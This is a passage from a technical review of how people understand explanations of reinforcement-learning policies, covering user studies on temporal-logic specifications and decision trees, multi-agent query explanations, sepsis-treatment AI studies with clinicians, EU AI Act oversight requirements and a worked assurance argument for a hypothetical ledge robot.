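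The task was harder than much of what people do with explanations, because participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. Siu and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier study by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers who knew LTL judged whether a single run satisfied a formula. The students and researchers did better, though they had more training and only two answers to choose from. But in one round, they weren't right significantly more often than wrong about runs that violated the formula.

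### Working through examples

One remedy is to make people work out what a specification allows before they judge it. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), with 55 adults and a simpler game. The agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of an opponent. Each participant judged ten STL formulas as valid or invalid.

A control group only had to read the formulas. Everyone else had to draw example runs before answering: three winning runs that satisfied the formula to answer "valid", or one losing run that satisfied it to answer "invalid". For some of these participants, software rejected any run that didn't satisfy the formula.

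| Condition | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing runs | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing runs with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from one another. After the researchers excluded people who gave up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, too few to reliably detect an improvement of less than about 15 percentage points. Scores were higher than in the earlier experiment, but these participants had two possible answers instead of three, so the increase doesn't show progress.

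The example runs people drew help explain why the exercise achieved so little. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs broke the formula they were supposed to satisfy, which means many people had misread it. But people could also draw correct runs and still reach the wrong conclusion. For invalid formulas, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that satisfied the formula. Three winning runs don't show that a formula is valid, because a single losing run that nobody drew would make it invalid. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing examples may focus people too narrowly on a few possibilities.

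### The same policy as a tree, a text and a program

Predicting what an agent will do in one situation is a less demanding test. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) gave this test to 231 people recruited online, using a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. The car's policy was a decision tree three levels deep. Each participant saw it as a tree, as a paragraph generated from the tree by a template, as a simplified and indented text, or as a program of "if" and "else" statements. Because all four versions described the policy exactly, differences in fidelity can't explain the results.

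Participants first watched a one-minute video of the car, then predicted its next actions in four short clips. They repeated the task with the explanation in front of them and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers calculated a score from both rounds:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{after}}\,\delta_i^{\text{after}} - \sum_{i=1}^{4} c_i^{\text{before}}\,\delta_i^{\text{before}}.$$

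Here $\delta_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and $c_i$ is the participant's confidence, from 0.2 to 1. A confident mistake therefore lowers the score more than a hesitant one.

The tree worked best. People who saw it got an estimated 1.3 more of the four predictions right than people who saw the simplified text, and 1.1 more than people who saw the template text. On the combined score, which can range from −8 to 8, people who saw the tree scored 2.5 points higher than people who saw the simplified text, and people who saw the program scored 1.4 points higher than the simplified-text group.

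Participants' opinions contradicted the accuracy results. They rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree or the program, and the program as harder to use than any other version. Ratings had also been an unreliable guide to accuracy with other explanations of agents, but here the versions differed only in presentation.

Tambwekar and Gombolay also tested whether a first impression matters. In the opening video, some participants saw the car reach a finish line and others saw it crash, although the same policy drove both times. The video significantly affected people's attitude to the agent, but the paper doesn't list it among the significant factors for prediction. Experience with computer science also affected how people perceived or used the explanations. Only 46 participants had any, or about a dozen per version if they were evenly spread, which is too few to show much about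 which version suits programmers.

These results are compatible with the failure of trees in the capture-the-flag experiment. A reader can predict the car's next action by following one path through at most three tests. Deciding whether a specification rules out every losing plan requires considering all the paths together, and the tests in the capture-the-flag trees were themselves temporal formulas. A small tree can help people predict what a policy will do in a given situation without helping them much to judge whether it could ever cause a crash. The car's tree had at most eight leaves, so the result may not carry over to trees with hundreds of nodes.

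### Landmarks instead of rules

An exact tree may also be the wrong kind of summary. VIPER's trees group states by the action the policy takes, so "go left" can apply to scattered places that have nothing else in common. Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022), in *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, instead try to show people where a policy is heading. Their method, SSX, works in three steps:

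1. Find the most likely path from each state to every other state when the agent follows the policy.
2. Group states that likely paths connect. A state is more likely to join a group if many paths out of the group pass through it.
3. Choose a few "strategic states" in each group to serve as landmarks.

For a group $\Phi$, let $C(s,\Phi)$ be the number of most likely paths that lead out of the group through state $s$, and let $\gamma(s,s')$ be the likelihood of the most likely path from $s$ to $s'$. SSX looks for strategic states $g_1,\dots,g_m$ that maximise

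$$\sum_{i} C(g_i,\Phi) - \lambda \sum_{i<j} \max\big(\gamma(g_i,g_j),\,\gamma(g_j,g_i)\big).$$

The first part favours states on many routes out of the group. The second penalises landmarks that the agent can easily reach from one another, so that they don't all mark the same route. In a grid world made of four connected rooms, SSX found the rooms almost exactly and chose the doorways as landmarks. For games with too many states, SSX covers only the states within a fixed number of moves of the current one.

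Luss and colleagues ran a user study in which people had to work out a policy's intent from VIPER's explanations or from strategic states. They report that participants understood the policy better with strategic states, and suggest that people find it easier to follow a series of intermediate goals.

A landmark carries less information than a rule. For the ledge robot, d = 2 is an obvious landmark, because 90 of 100 runs from d = 4 pass through it. Knowing this landmark would help a visitor follow what the robot is doing, but the visitor still wouldn't know that every fall happens from d = 2, or what the robot would do at d = 3.

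### Answering questions about a team of robots

Designers can also hide the logic from users and let them ask questions. This suits teams of robots, because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the size of the team. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) first build a simplified MDP from recorded runs of a trained team. Each state contains only a few yes-or-no facts about each robot, such as whether it has detected a victim. They estimate the transition probabilities by counting how often each transition occurs in the recordings.

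To summarise the policy, their program finds the most probable path to the goal. It gives each transition a weight of $-\log T(s,a,s')$, so the path with the lowest total weight has the highest probability. It then charts, in order, which robots completed each task. Like the most probable transitions in van der Waa and colleagues' method, this path can leave out a risk such as the ledge robot's falls.

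The program can also answer questions such as "When does robot III rescue the victim?" It calculates a minimal logical expression that distinguishes the states where the robot does this from those where it doesn't, then uses a template to turn the expression into a sentence. In one example, robot III rescues the victim when it detects the victim and so does robot I or robot II.

Before this calculation, a filter removes irrelevant robots and facts. On the largest tasks, answering "when" and "why not" questions took more than an hour without the filter and less than four seconds with it. The filter relies on a designer's knowledge of which robots must cooperate, so some of the useful content of an answer comes from the designer rather than from analysing the policy.

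Questions about sequences of tasks need temporal logic. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, let a user ask why the robots don't complete certain tasks in a certain order. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ stand for "these robots complete this task", the program translates the request into

$$P_{>0}\big[\Diamond(\tau_1 \wedge \Diamond\,\tau_2)\big],$$

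which means that there is some chance of $\tau_1$ happening and $\tau_2$ happening later. A probabilistic model checker then searches the simplified MDP for a path that fits. If there isn't one, the program runs the robots again from the states that came closest to the request, and repeats the check.

If the request still fails, the program explains each problem in turn. In the paper's example, a user wants robots I and II to remove an obstacle, robot I to rescue a victim, and robots II and III to fight a fire, in that order. The program finds that the obstacle is gone only in states where the fire is already out, so it reports that the robots must fight the fire first. It corrects the order and checks again. The rescue then fails because robot III takes part in every recorded rescue, so the program reports that robot I needs robot III's help. The corrected plan passes the next check, and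 the explanation is complete.

Both papers include a user study in which every participant used both kinds of explanation being compared:

| Participants | Explanation | Compared with | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 (2022) | Chart of tasks | Animation of the same path | 1.8 and 0.9 out of 2 |
| 116 (2022) | Filtered answers | Unfiltered answers | 5.2 and 2.3 out of 6 |
| 88 (2023) | All obstacles to a plan | First obstacle only | 3.1 and 0.6 out of 4 |

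Boggess and colleagues' 2022 analysis treats every answer as if it came from a different person. A paired test on 116 people has 115 degrees of freedom, but they report 462 and 1,390. The measured differences are large enough that a correct analysis would probably not change the conclusion.

People could clearly use these explanations, but the comparisons measure the effect of missing information more than the effect of logic. A sample question in the 2022 study was which robots are required to remove an obstacle, and the chart lists them. In the 2023 study, participants read why one plan would fail and then decided whether another would work. In the published example, the new plan fixes the first problem but not the second. Someone who has read only about the first problem would reasonably expect the new plan to work. That may be why the comparison group scored 0.6 out of 4, when random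 guessing would have scored 2 on average.

The formal guarantee is also weaker than it appears. Boggess and colleagues argue that the real robots must be able to follow any path the model checker finds, because every step of the path occurred in some recording. But two recordings can pass through the same simplified state with the robots standing in different places. The simplified MDP then contains a path that starts like one recording and ends like the other, even if no real run could follow it. A verdict that a plan is impossible also depends on the recordings, which the researchers acknowledge by calling it true "with high probability".

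### Searching for clips of behaviour

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai and Amir, 2025) explains agents with video instead of sentences. A user describes a behaviour through an interface, and the system translates the description into a formula in a fragment of LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. It then uses automata theory to find matching behaviour and shows the user clips of it.

An automaton is a simple machine that reads a run one step at a time and tracks how much of a pattern it has seen. Suppose the dock supervisor wants to see runs in which the ledge robot goes slow and later falls. The automaton checks for a slow move, then for a fall, and accepts the run if it finds both in that order. The supervisor doesn't have to read the equivalent formula, $F(\text{slow} \wedge F(\text{fall}))$.

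Amitai and Amir report from user studies that people without specialist training could understand and write queries, and that the system helped them identify faulty behaviour. The approach combines an exact search with well-chosen examples of behaviour, the kind of evidence that has worked best in other user studies. But finding no clip of a behaviour doesn't prove that it never happens. The robot falls in 9 runs out of 100, so if the supervisor searched 20 recorded runs, there would be a 15 per cent chance that none included a fall.

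### Can experts or software do the checking?

Defenders of formal explanations can reply that the public isn't their audience. In the capture-the-flag experiment, people with more experience of formal methods scored higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, or about 8 per cent of the variation in rank. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

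Older studies of Z, a language for specifying software, suggest that training improves understanding slowly. According to Siu and colleagues, Vinter and colleagues found that trained computer scientists still applied everyday reasoning to formal statements. Years of experience predicted accuracy best, while short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer tested students in a course on specification and verification. The students recognised symbols correctly 89 per cent of the time but scored only 63 per cent on incomplete operations.

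This evidence doesn't rule out effective training, especially as Hurley and colleagues tested only one session. Formal methods experts mostly practise writing specifications rather than finding loopholes in them. Siu and colleagues suggest learning from auditors, quality inspectors and lawyers, who look for ways to break rules. Nobody in these experiments received that kind of training.

Software could have answered every question in both STL experiments because the rules for winning were exact, so a stronger reply is that nobody needs to check a formula by reading it. Hurley and colleagues accept that software could have done this, and explain that winning stands in for intentions that are hard to write down, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They distinguish verification, which checks that a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that the requirements match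 what people need. A solver can do verification, which is much of the work, but validation requires a person to compare the formula with an intention that nobody has formalised. Writing that intention as another formula would only create another formula to validate. Hurley and colleagues also cite Nancy Leveson's observation that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, which validation is meant to catch, rather than from mistakes in implementing them.

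*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a paper on specifying dangerous traffic situations, describes a tool called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, and the tool generates an example that satisfies it. If the example isn't what the user had in mind, the user revises the formula. The researchers found this useful even for people with a background in logic, such as themselves, but they were reporting their own experience, not a controlled test.

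The choice of example is crucial. For the rule $F_{[0,3]}(d \le 1)$, a run that docks would reassure the user, while a run that falls would expose the mistake. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people a varied set of runs that only just satisfy a formula. STL makes this possible because it can measure the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. For example, a run whose smallest distance is 1 satisfies $G_{[0,3]}(d \ge 1)$ with no margin. Siu and colleagues also suggest asking people which of several specifications is valid, so that they can't simply approve the one they are shown.

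### What plain language can lose

An alternative is to translate formal results into ordinary sentences, but short sentences tend to drop the conditions that these results usually depend on. For example, a formal result might be that if the robot starts at d = 4 and slides one time in ten, it falls with probability 0.09. Shortening this to "the robot rarely falls" leaves out the starting point, the assumption about the floor and the probability, and would mislead someone who uses the robot on a wet floor.

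A mechanical translation of a formula into words can keep every condition, but it may be as hard to use as the formula. The text in the capture-the-flag experiment translated each symbol but didn't significantly improve accuracy. The template text for the self-driving car was also exact, but people predicted better with the tree than with the text.

Templates can add meaning as well as lose it. In the recordings analyzed by Boggess and colleagues' program, the robots remove the obstacle only after fighting the fire. The program's explanation, however, is that the robots "cannot" remove the obstacle because the fire "must" come first. That order may be a rule of the environment, or just a pattern in this policy that further training could change. A supervisor can't tell which from the recordings alone, but one who reads "cannot" will probably assume that retraining is pointless.

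Translating English into LTL also causes errors. In the study by Greenman and colleagues, people made many mistakes doing this, though they tended to do well when translating LTL into English. A user who types a question freely may therefore get a correct answer to a question they didn't mean to ask. Fixed query forms, like those used for the robot teams, reduce this risk by limiting what people can ask. For free text, software could convert an explanation back into explicit rules, as Terra and colleagues do, and compare those rules with the original result.

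Such checks matter because readers may not notice when an explanation is incomplete. In the 2023 experiment on robot plans, participants made far more mistakes with explanations that left out obstacles than with complete ones, but they did not rate the explanations with omissions as significantly less complete.

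## Trade-offs in safety-critical deployments

Failing to notice what an explanation leaves out is a serious problem in intensive care, where a doctor may have only minutes to accept or reject a computer's advice. Researchers have tried to use RL to advise doctors on sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs in response to an infection. Some researchers have tested how doctors respond to the advice, and others have checked the policies that produce it.

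### A policy learned from hospital records

Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much or too little of either can kill, and experts disagree about the best doses for an individual patient. The best-known RL system for recommending these doses is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. The system sorts patients into 750 states by their measurements and chooses among 25 actions, which combine five levels of fluids with five of vasopressors. It calculates a $Q$ value for each action in each state from past patients' treatment and survival, and every four hours it recommends the action with the highest value.

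Researchers can't let an untested policy treat patients to see how many survive. They usually estimate its value by weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to past patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy would. If $G_i$ is the return from patient $i$'s record, $\pi$ the new policy and $\pi_b$ the doctors' own behaviour, the estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

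Suppose dock workers had driven the ledge robot by remote control, choosing "slow" or "fast" at random. To evaluate the trained policy, a researcher would use only the runs in which the workers happened to go fast at d = 4 and slow at d = 2. Long records rarely match a policy at every step. If doctors agreed with a policy at 90 per cent of steps, independently each time, only about 4 per cent of 30-step records would match it completely, so the estimate can depend on a few patients.

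### Explanations changed opinions more than decisions

Sivaraman and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician with newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system. Each clinician treated four patients on screen. They had no advice for the first patient and a written recommendation for the second. For the third, they saw the recommendation and a chart of the five features that contributed most to the patient's classification. For the fourth, the chart instead compared five treatments and showed how often doctors had used each. The researchers picked cases where the advice differed from what doctors had usually done.

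Clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with the feature chart than as text alone, and said the chart version raised their confidence more. But they chose the recommended combination about 42 per cent of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33 per cent when they hadn't seen the advice. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference is between ten decisions and eight. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and practice or fatigue could have hidden one because the conditions always came in the same order.

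Another problem was that the feature chart explained why the system had put a patient in a particular state, while clinicians wanted to know why one treatment was better than another in that state. One clinician couldn't see why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should favour fluids over vasopressors, which the chart could not explain, and went against the advice.

A larger experiment gave a similar result. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe doses for 16 patients each. Depending on the case, doctors saw no advice, the doses other doctors had prescribed, a dose suggested by AI, or that dose with a list of important features. Compared with no advice, the AI suggestion shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without an explanation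 and 85 ml per hour with one. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount either way. These averages ignore the direction of the shift, so they include some chance variation, but they provide no evidence that the explanation made the advice more influential.

Doctors rated the explanations around 2 out of 5 on average, and their ratings had no relationship to how closely they followed the explained advice. Some commented that the listed features made no physiological sense. Nagendran and colleagues rightly doubt that such ratings are a valid way to evaluate explanations. However, their experiment had no agreed correct doses and measured influence on doctors rather than benefit, so an explanation that moved doctors closer to bad advice would have looked more effective.

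### Stopping unsafe advice

The better test is appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 38 physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients, with safe advice for four and unsafe advice, such as an extreme overdose, for two. The researchers then asked whether the physician would stop the treatment if the system were about to give it automatically.

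Physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the safe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent for the unsafe recommendations, but that figure includes cases where a physician asked for a senior colleague's opinion without stopping the treatment. A senior colleague would probably have stopped it, but the experiment didn't test this. The nurse also tried up to three times, following a script, to change each physician's mind about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed from stopping it to accepting it.

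Unsafe advice should be much rarer in a hospital than the one recommendation in three used in the experiment, so these rates would have different consequences there. Suppose 100 of 10,000 recommendations are unsafe. At the rates in the experiment, doctors would stop 83 of these and let 17 through. They would also stop 2,871 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about 97 per cent of their interventions would be against safe advice, which might make them less watchful. The unsafe doses in the experiment were also extreme, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, so doctors may miss more errors when the dose is only moderately wrong.

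Every recommendation came with four explanations: how much higher its $Q$ value was than those of the alternatives, how it was expected to change the patient's risk of death, the five most important features, and the three most influential training examples. No physician saw the advice without these explanations, so the experiment can't establish whether they helped. The researchers had also invented the advice, so there was no policy that the explanations could describe accurately or inaccurately.

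*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) studied attention in the half of the physicians who provided usable eye-tracking data. Physicians' eyes rested on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. For the explanations, the averages were 94 and 75, which is not a significant difference. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence that physicians relied more on explanations when advice was unsafe, but they acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference reliably. The average for explanations was about 25 per cent higher with unsafe advice, so the data are compatible with physicians turning to explanations when something looked wrong. Even a clear increase would not show that the explanations helped them decide.

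### Safety checks on the AI Clinician

An unsafe recommendation that the system never makes is one that no doctor has to catch. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, looked for such recommendations using AMLAS, a method for tracing the hazards of a whole system to requirements for its machine-learning parts. From expert opinion and medical literature, they defined four hazards and counted how often doctors' recorded decisions matched them:

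| Hazard | Doctors' decisions that matched |
|---|---|
| Low blood pressure, but no vasopressors and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| High blood pressure, but the maximum dose of vasopressors | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins, but no fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of excess fluid, but the maximum dose of fluid | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

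Overall, doctors made one of these hazardous decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 recorded points. The original AI Clinician would have done so at 20,079. Festor and colleagues retrained it with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the number to 18,929, or 12 per cent fewer than the doctors.

That is an improvement, but a system with "safety constraints" still recommended what its designers consider dangerous almost 19,000 times. A penalty only lowers the value the learning algorithm assigns to an action. All four hazards are simple conditions on a patient's measurements and the dose, so a basic shield that filters the system's output could have blocked every one of these recommendations. The count also comes from the training data, not from new patients. Since the states in that data came from doctors' treatment, the count doesn't cover states that patients might reach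 only under the AI Clinician's treatment.

It is also unclear whether blocking the hazards is always right. Doctors left low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the cases, often in patients who were less ill by other measures. Festor and colleagues suggest that this may be why the doctors tolerated it. If so, the first hazard counts some good decisions as errors, and a system that avoids it will treat some patients unnecessarily. The retrained system did recommend low doses of vasopressors more often.

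*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) goes further by following a policy over time. It applies the tool used for the platelet and bridge policies to a sepsis MDP derived from about 17,000 patient records. The paper concludes that the trained policy relies mainly on past doses rather than on changes in the patient's condition, a weakness that ordinary evaluation would not reveal. This reliance would worry a doctor, but sicker patients have usually received more drugs, so past doses also contain information about the patient's condition. Importance scores alone can't distinguish a policy that ignores the patient's condition from one that infers it from the doses.

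Transition probabilities taken from hospital records can rest on very few patients. The version of the AI Clinician built by Sivaraman and colleagues estimated an action's value in a state if more than five records included that action in that state. If a model used the same rule and one of six patients had died, it would contain a death rate of 17 per cent. A model checker would treat that rate as exact, although the data would be compatible with anything from 0.4 to 64 per cent.

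Doctors also use information that the records leave out, a problem that more records wouldn't solve. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in the study by Sivaraman and colleagues wanted to examine the patient at the bedside, for instance with ultrasound, before deciding. Suppose the dock workers had driven the ledge robot fast only when the floor looked dry, but hadn't recorded the floor's condition. Their records could show fewer slides at "fast" than at "slow", and a model built from them would make speed look safe on a wet floor.

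### Doctors change the advice they receive

A check on the AI Clinician covers only its recommendations, and the doctor decides what treatment the patient receives. In the 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues, 12 of the 24 clinicians negotiated, which could mean accepting the fluids but not the vasopressors, changing the dose, or first waiting to see how the patient responded. Another 7 ignored the advice, 3 accepted or rejected it as a whole, and 2 always accepted at least part of it.

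Mixing two reasonable plans can produce a bad one. A doctor who would have given plenty of fluid and no vasopressors might see a recommendation for vasopressors and little fluid. If she reduces the fluid but still withholds the vasopressors, the patient gets too little of both. A proof about the system's policy wouldn't cover this combination. Covering it would require an MDP that models how doctors respond to advice, and that model can only come from studies of doctors.

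Partial acceptance can also improve on poor advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, studied this with 228 American critical-care physicians. Their system finds similar past patients and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate among them, rather than using RL. On records from 6,928 patients, weighted importance sampling estimated a higher value for its advice than for doctors' decisions overall. But this average hid a weakness among patients with many abnormal measurements, the cases where doctors most wanted help. For these patients, the advice had a lower estimated value than the doctors' decisions, though not significantly so.

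The researchers then gave physicians six complex cases of this kind, with 14 to 16 possible treatments each. A panel of five specialists had rated every treatment. Some physicians saw one recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and some saw one to three options to avoid.

| Advice | Best-rated treatment chosen | If physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
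| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation did much better than they would have by always following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a similar but better treatment, and a few said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. They did significantly better than physicians who saw options to avoid (p = 0.002), but their advantage over physicians without advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

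That comparison matters for shields that only advise people, because such shields would also list actions to avoid. When the list wrongly included good treatments, physicians chose the listed treatments only 4.1 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent for physicians without advice. Many physicians also said they would rather know what to do than what not to do. A shield built on an accurate model would make fewer such mistakes, but a physician couldn't tell from the list whether the model was accurate.

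*Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (2026) reports that critical-care clinicians found AI advice disruptive for straightforward decisions, such as whether to treat low blood pressure, but more welcome for decisions that involved more discretion, such as how much fluid to give. Designers may therefore have to choose between giving advice that clinicians find disruptive and giving advice on cases where the system is least reliable.

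### Costs and failures of the two approaches

User studies and formal methods need different resources and go wrong in different ways:

| | User studies | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claim supported | How often the participants made good decisions in the cases tested | Whether, or how probably, a policy meets a specification in a stated model |
| Main assumptions | Participants, cases and working conditions resemble real ones | The model matches the world, and the specification covers the relevant harms |
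| Typical failures | Unrepresentative participants, or misplaced trust that a short test misses | Wrong probabilities, missing features or a missing hazard |
| Main cost | Participants' time, especially specialists' | Building and validating the model |
| Limit on scale | Rare errors require very large samples | Computation grows quickly with the number of features |
| Before operation | Test whether operators understand the display and reject bad advice | Check the policy and compute a shield |
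| During operation | Monitor how often operators override the system | Block risky actions and compare events with the model |
| After an incident | Interview operators and replay the case with others | Compute sufficient reasons and what another policy would have done |

The experiment in the simulated ward took about an hour of each physician's time and produced 76 responses to unsafe advice. That was enough to show that doctors miss some unsafe recommendations, but showing that they rarely do would take far more responses. To be 95 per cent confident that operators miss fewer than one unsafe recommendation in 100, a researcher would need about 300 independent trials with no misses, or about 3,000 for one in 1,000. A model checker can calculate a probability that small without any trials, as long as the probabilities in its model are right.

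Retraining also affects the two approaches differently. Developers may retrain an agent whenever its environment changes, and Retzlaff and colleagues list the choice between a fixed policy and continued learning among the decisions developers face after deployment. Each new policy needs a new proof, but this may only mean rerunning the same check if the environment hasn't changed. Repeating a user study with doctors for every version would be impractical. The old results may still apply if the display and the quality of the advice stay the same, but someone has to justify that assumption.

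Engineers sometimes train a second network to certify that a system will stay within safe limits. According to Marzari and colleagues, the second network must then be verified instead, which is just as hard, and the approach adds further assumptions about the model.

Misplaced trust is harder to notice during normal operation than a wrong probability. If the ledge robot slides three times in ten instead of once, a record of its moves will soon show this. But a supervisor who accepts all advice without thinking and one who checks it carefully behave the same as long as the advice is good. To tell them apart, a researcher has to give them bad advice, as Festor and colleagues did in their simulation.

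The hardest faults to find with formal methods are hazards that nobody has specified. Gross could check the platelet policy for stockouts only because somebody had identified them as a problem. Users can help find hazards that were left out. The clinicians who tried the AI Clinician noticed faults that its value estimates hadn't revealed. One compared a recommended dose of 75 ml of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". Formal methods can in turn improve user studies by finding rare states in which to test operators, such as the ledge robot's d = 3.

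Even a large study can have unrepresentative participants. The 228 physicians in the 2026 experiment came from lists of 1,691, and most were academics who specialised in lung medicine. Sivaraman and colleagues note that all were willing to take part in research on AI. Physicians who distrust AI may have stayed away, and they might ignore good advice more often. A wrong model, by contrast, exposes everyone who uses the system to the same error at the same time.

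### What the rules require

Articles 13 and 14 of the European Union's AI Act set binding requirements for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Each system's instructions must give its level of accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, information that helps explain its output.

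Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as certain uses in employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by specified EU safety laws.

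Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 requires a mathematical proof, a user study or a particular method of explanation. A designer could believe that a feature chart satisfies Article 13 even if it doesn't help any doctor interpret a recommendation. Experiments like the one in the simulated ward provide more direct evidence for Article 14 because they measure whether people actually stop unsafe output. A proof about the policy is relevant to the information about accuracy and risks in the instructions, but it can't show that human oversight works.

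Aviation has its own safety law, and the AI Act requires the European Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new aviation rules for AI safety components. Guidance on machine-learning systems from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) distinguishes the explanations that pilots and controllers need during operation from those that developers and accident investigators need. EASA and Collins Aerospace have also studied how formal methods could provide evidence that such systems are reliable. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed provisions for trustworthy AI. Guidance and consultation drafts don't create legal duties by themselves, but they indicate what evidence a regulator is likely to expect.

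The US Food and Drug Administration has proposed a framework for overseeing medical AI throughout a product's life. Festor and colleagues suggest that hazard analysis like theirs could provide some of the evidence the framework would require before a product goes on sale.

### An assurance argument for the ledge robot

Safety engineers combine different kinds of evidence in an assurance argument, which connects a safety claim to the evidence for each step. Suppose the ledge robot's owners will accept at most 3 falls in 100 runs from d = 4. No policy alone can meet this limit, because the lowest possible risk is 0.09. They therefore program the robot to pause at d = 2, where a supervisor can let it continue or move it safely to the dock by hand. A display shows her that one slow move in ten from this position ends in a fall. The owners also keep the shield, which allows "fast" only at d =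 4.

Let $r$ be the probability that a run reaches d = 2, $s$ the probability that the robot slides on a move, and $q$ the probability that the supervisor moves it by hand. If she is equally likely to do so whether or not the robot would have slid, then

$$P(\text{fall}) = r \times s \times (1-q).$$

The argument has four steps:

1. **Proof.** A model checker examines every policy that the shield allows. It proves that the robot can fall only from d = 2, and that $r$ is at most 0.91 when $s$ is 0.1. It also confirms that the sentence on the display is true of the model.
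2. **Measurement.** The owners record 300 moves on the real floor and count 30 slides. This gives 95 per cent confidence that $s$ is no higher than about 0.133. At that value, $r$ is at most 0.885.
3. **Test with operators.** Forty supervisors each work a simulated shift and face one pause at d = 2 that the researchers have chosen in advance to score. Thirty-six move the robot by hand, which gives 95 per cent confidence that $q$ is at least 0.78.
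4. **Calculation.** With the least favourable values from the measurement and the test, the risk of a fall is 0.885 × 0.133 × 0.22, or about 0.026. This is below the limit of 0.03.

Each of the two bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the owners can be at least 90 per cent confident in the result if the assumptions hold. They would have faced a risk of about 0.09 with the proof alone. The test alone would have shown that most supervisors intervene, but not that they need to do so only at d = 2.

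The argument doesn't show that the explanation on the display made supervisors intervene. To show that, the researchers would need a comparison group that saw the pause without the explanation. The owners can accept the robot without knowing this, but they would need to know it before claiming that the explanation improves safety.

Several assumptions remain unsupported. If the floor gets wet and $s$ rises to 0.3, the risk could reach about 0.05, even with equally attentive supervisors. The owners would have to repeat the measurements in wet conditions or keep the robot off a wet floor. Neither the proof nor the test covers a failure of the robot's distance sensor, in which case the robot might not pause at d = 2.

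A simulated shift also can't show how supervisors will behave after six months. A robot that continues from d = 2 docks safely nine times out of ten, so supervisors may come to see moving it by hand as unnecessary. Even at the expected slide rate of 0.1, the risk would exceed the limit if $q$ fell below about 0.67. The owners could log how often supervisors intervene to detect such a fall, or they could make hand-docking compulsory, which would replace the supervisor's judgment with a fixed rule and require about 90 manual moves in every 100 runs.

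Finally, the specification covers only falls by the robot. Moving a heavy machine by hand near a ledge could injure the supervisor, and the model, the test and the limit of 3 in 100 all omit that risk.
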